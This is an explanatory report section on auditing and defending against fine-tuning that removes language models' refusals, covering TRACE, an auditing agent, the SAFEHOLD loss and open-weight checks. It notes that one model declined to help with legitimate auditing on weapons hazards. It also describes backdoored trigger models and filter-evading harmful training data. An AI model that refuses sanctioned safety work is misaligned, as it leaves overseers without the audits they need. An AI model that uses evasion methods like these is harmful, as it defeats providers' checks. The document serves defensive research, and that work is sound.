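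TRACE may still miss an unlocked area. Its harmful references came from general collections, and the main experiments did not test models trained to comply in one area alone. It scored 0.23, worse than chance, on models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a secret trigger, a kind of training its references did not represent. Adding suitable references raised the score to 0.72. A provider could add references for each severe hazard, but it would have to deliberately train models to comply in those areas and keep those models secure. Each parent model needs its own set of references, though four to eight models of each kind were enough to come close to the full method's performance.

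### Agents that inspect the data and the model

A fine-tuning provider has the customer's training data, which outside auditors usually lack. Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent access to this data, the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent could read individual examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, run the HEx-PHI benchmark and adapt its prompts to what it noticed in the data. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

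They tested it on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, all designed so that each training example looked harmless to a content filter, and on five ordinary jobs. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs that the agent flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| HEx-PHI alone | 19.4% |
| Training data alone | 23.1% |
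| Data, questions and HEx-PHI | 35.6% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could read the data and then decide what to test. This could solve the problem of missing categories for an unlocked area, since an agent that found chemistry in the data could test for chemical weapons even if HEx-PHI does not cover them. But none of the eight jobs was meant to unlock a single area, so the 56.2% is not an estimate for that case. An undisguised set of malware examples would presumably be easier to spot. The subject of the data does not reliably predict which refusals will weaken, so the provider would still need the broad audit.

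The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on only 100 audits of ordinary jobs for each set of tools, 20 for each of the five models, so a rate of 1% means a single false alarm. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the agent with all the tools flagged only 6.2% of audits of harmful jobs. Combining ten audits of each job worked much better. With just the data and questions to the models, a second agent that reviewed all ten reports flagged 49.4% with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one audit, but this took more than ten times as much work per job.

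Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, a large provider could get far more false alarms than correct flags. If ten of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would flag about six of them and about 100 ordinary ones, so only around one flag in 19 would be correct. Some of the false alarms might still be useful, because Egler and colleagues found that a few of the ordinary jobs had weakened the model's safeguards. A provider could use the flags to select jobs for closer review, but blocking every flagged job would mostly block innocent customers.

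The auditing agent's own refusals can also hinder an audit. The team used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 made it decline to engage with material on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A provider would therefore need an agent that is allowed to work on the hazards where a missed change matters most.

### Keeping refusals in place during training

All of these methods look for damage after it has happened. SAFEHOLD, the defense that Tian and colleagues released in November 2026, tries to prevent it. Before training starts, the provider chooses eight harmful prompts and writes one refusal. These stay the same whatever the customer uploads. At every step, training then minimizes

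total loss = customer's loss + *λ*₁ × anchoring loss + *λ*₂ × refusal loss

The customer's loss rewards learning the uploaded examples. The anchoring loss penalizes the model if the probabilities it gives to the first token of its reply to the eight prompts move away from the parent's. For each prompt it is

Σ *p*(*v*) × ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

where *p*(*v*) is the model's current probability for token *v*, and *q*(*v*) is the parent's. Suppose there were only two possible openings, and the parent began a refusal with probability 0.9. If training lowered that to 0.85, the penalty would be about 0.01. At 0.5 it would be 0.51. Small drifts therefore cost the model almost nothing, while large ones cost a lot.

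The refusal loss trains the model to produce the whole refusal, because a model that starts to refuse may still comply. Tian and colleagues looked at 68 requests for which one harmfully trained model had a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 of opening with a refusal. On 52 of them, the model began to refuse and then gave harmful content.

SAFEHOLD was tested on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using general harmful training data and three sets of malicious-code requests. The table gives averages in percent.

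| | Parent models | Harmful training, no defense | Harmful training with SAFEHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 52.0 | 95.1 | 23.1 |
| Harmless prompts declined | 4.3 | 59.0 | 2.7 |
| Programming tasks solved | 42.0 | 38.2 | 48.4 |

The defended models were safer on average than their parents, which had been fairly weak on malicious code. Training on a refusal throughout fine-tuning evidently added to the parents' existing refusals. The best of five competing defenses left an attack success rate of 47.4%. SAFEHOLD needed both of its added losses, since the rate was 71.9% with anchoring alone and 43.3% with the refusal loss alone.

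The results depend heavily on the balance between the losses. Halving the weight on the refusal loss raised the average attack success rate from 23.1% to about 48%, and doubling it raised the rate to about 38%. A provider would have to tune the balance for its own models, and the best setting might change with the customer's data. Protection also varied between models, and Mistral still answered 32% to 45% of the malicious-code requests harmfully, depending on the test.

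It is unclear whether the eight prompts could protect an area that none of them covers. They protected against hundreds of requests that the model had not practiced refusing, but the team drew them at random from a general benchmark and does not list their topics, so some may have concerned hacking or malware. All the safety tests were about malicious code, so the results also don't show whether refusals in other areas survived.

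Safety training on harassment alone carried over only partly to chemical and biological requests, so eight prompts might protect nearby areas well but distant ones less well.

Training on a single area would be a harder test of the defense than training on the general harmful data that Tian and colleagues used. If none of the eight fixed prompts concerned the target area, the defense might preserve refusals everywhere except there. It would then remove the spillover into other areas that might have alerted an auditor. No one seems to have tested this. A straightforward experiment would leave one area out of the fixed prompts, train the model on that area, and measure refusals in all areas. Until someone does this, a provider would be wise to include several prompts for each severe hazard and still audit the finished model.

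Hossain and colleagues tried a related defense for guard models. They penalized changes to the internal patterns that separate harmful from harmless prompts, weighting the most important patterns more heavily. With the penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 15 of 20 prompts (75%) after the harmless training that had otherwise wiped out its refusals. Twenty prompts are too few to show whether any particular area remained exposed.

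### What remains once the weights are public

A provider can use all of these measures because it has the original and fine-tuned models and the training data, and it controls the training. When someone else checks a modified open-weight model, their options depend on which models and data they can get.

| Measure | What it requires | Usable on a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by category | Both models | Yes, but without the parent it shows only current rates |
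| Topic discovery | The model, and control over how its replies begin | Yes |
| Comparing activations or token scores | Both models | Yes, if the parent is known |
| TRACE | Both sets of weights and reference models | Yes, if the parent is known |
| Auditing agent | Both models and the training data | Only in a weaker form, without the data |
| SAFEHOLD | Control of the training | No |

Most methods in the table depend on knowing the parent model, though an approximate match may sometimes be enough. Minder and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on five sets of false facts. They could identify the training subject about as well by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original base model as by comparing it with the chat model it was trained from. Nobody has shown that this also works when fine-tuning removes refusals.

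Losing the training data is a bigger problem, because Egler and colleagues' agent would then have only questions and a standard benchmark, which did poorly on their own. Methods that use the weights or activations don't need that data, so they are more promising for public models. For example, a site that hosts such models could run TRACE on each upload that lists its parent model and send those with high scores for a category-by-category audit. Bao and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the site would first have to check that the scores are also reliable for other training methods and larger models.

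Such checks would help people who download a model that someone else has altered, but they would not stop a person who unlocks a model and never uploads it. The developer can only guard against that before release, by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and further training can undo some of that protection too.
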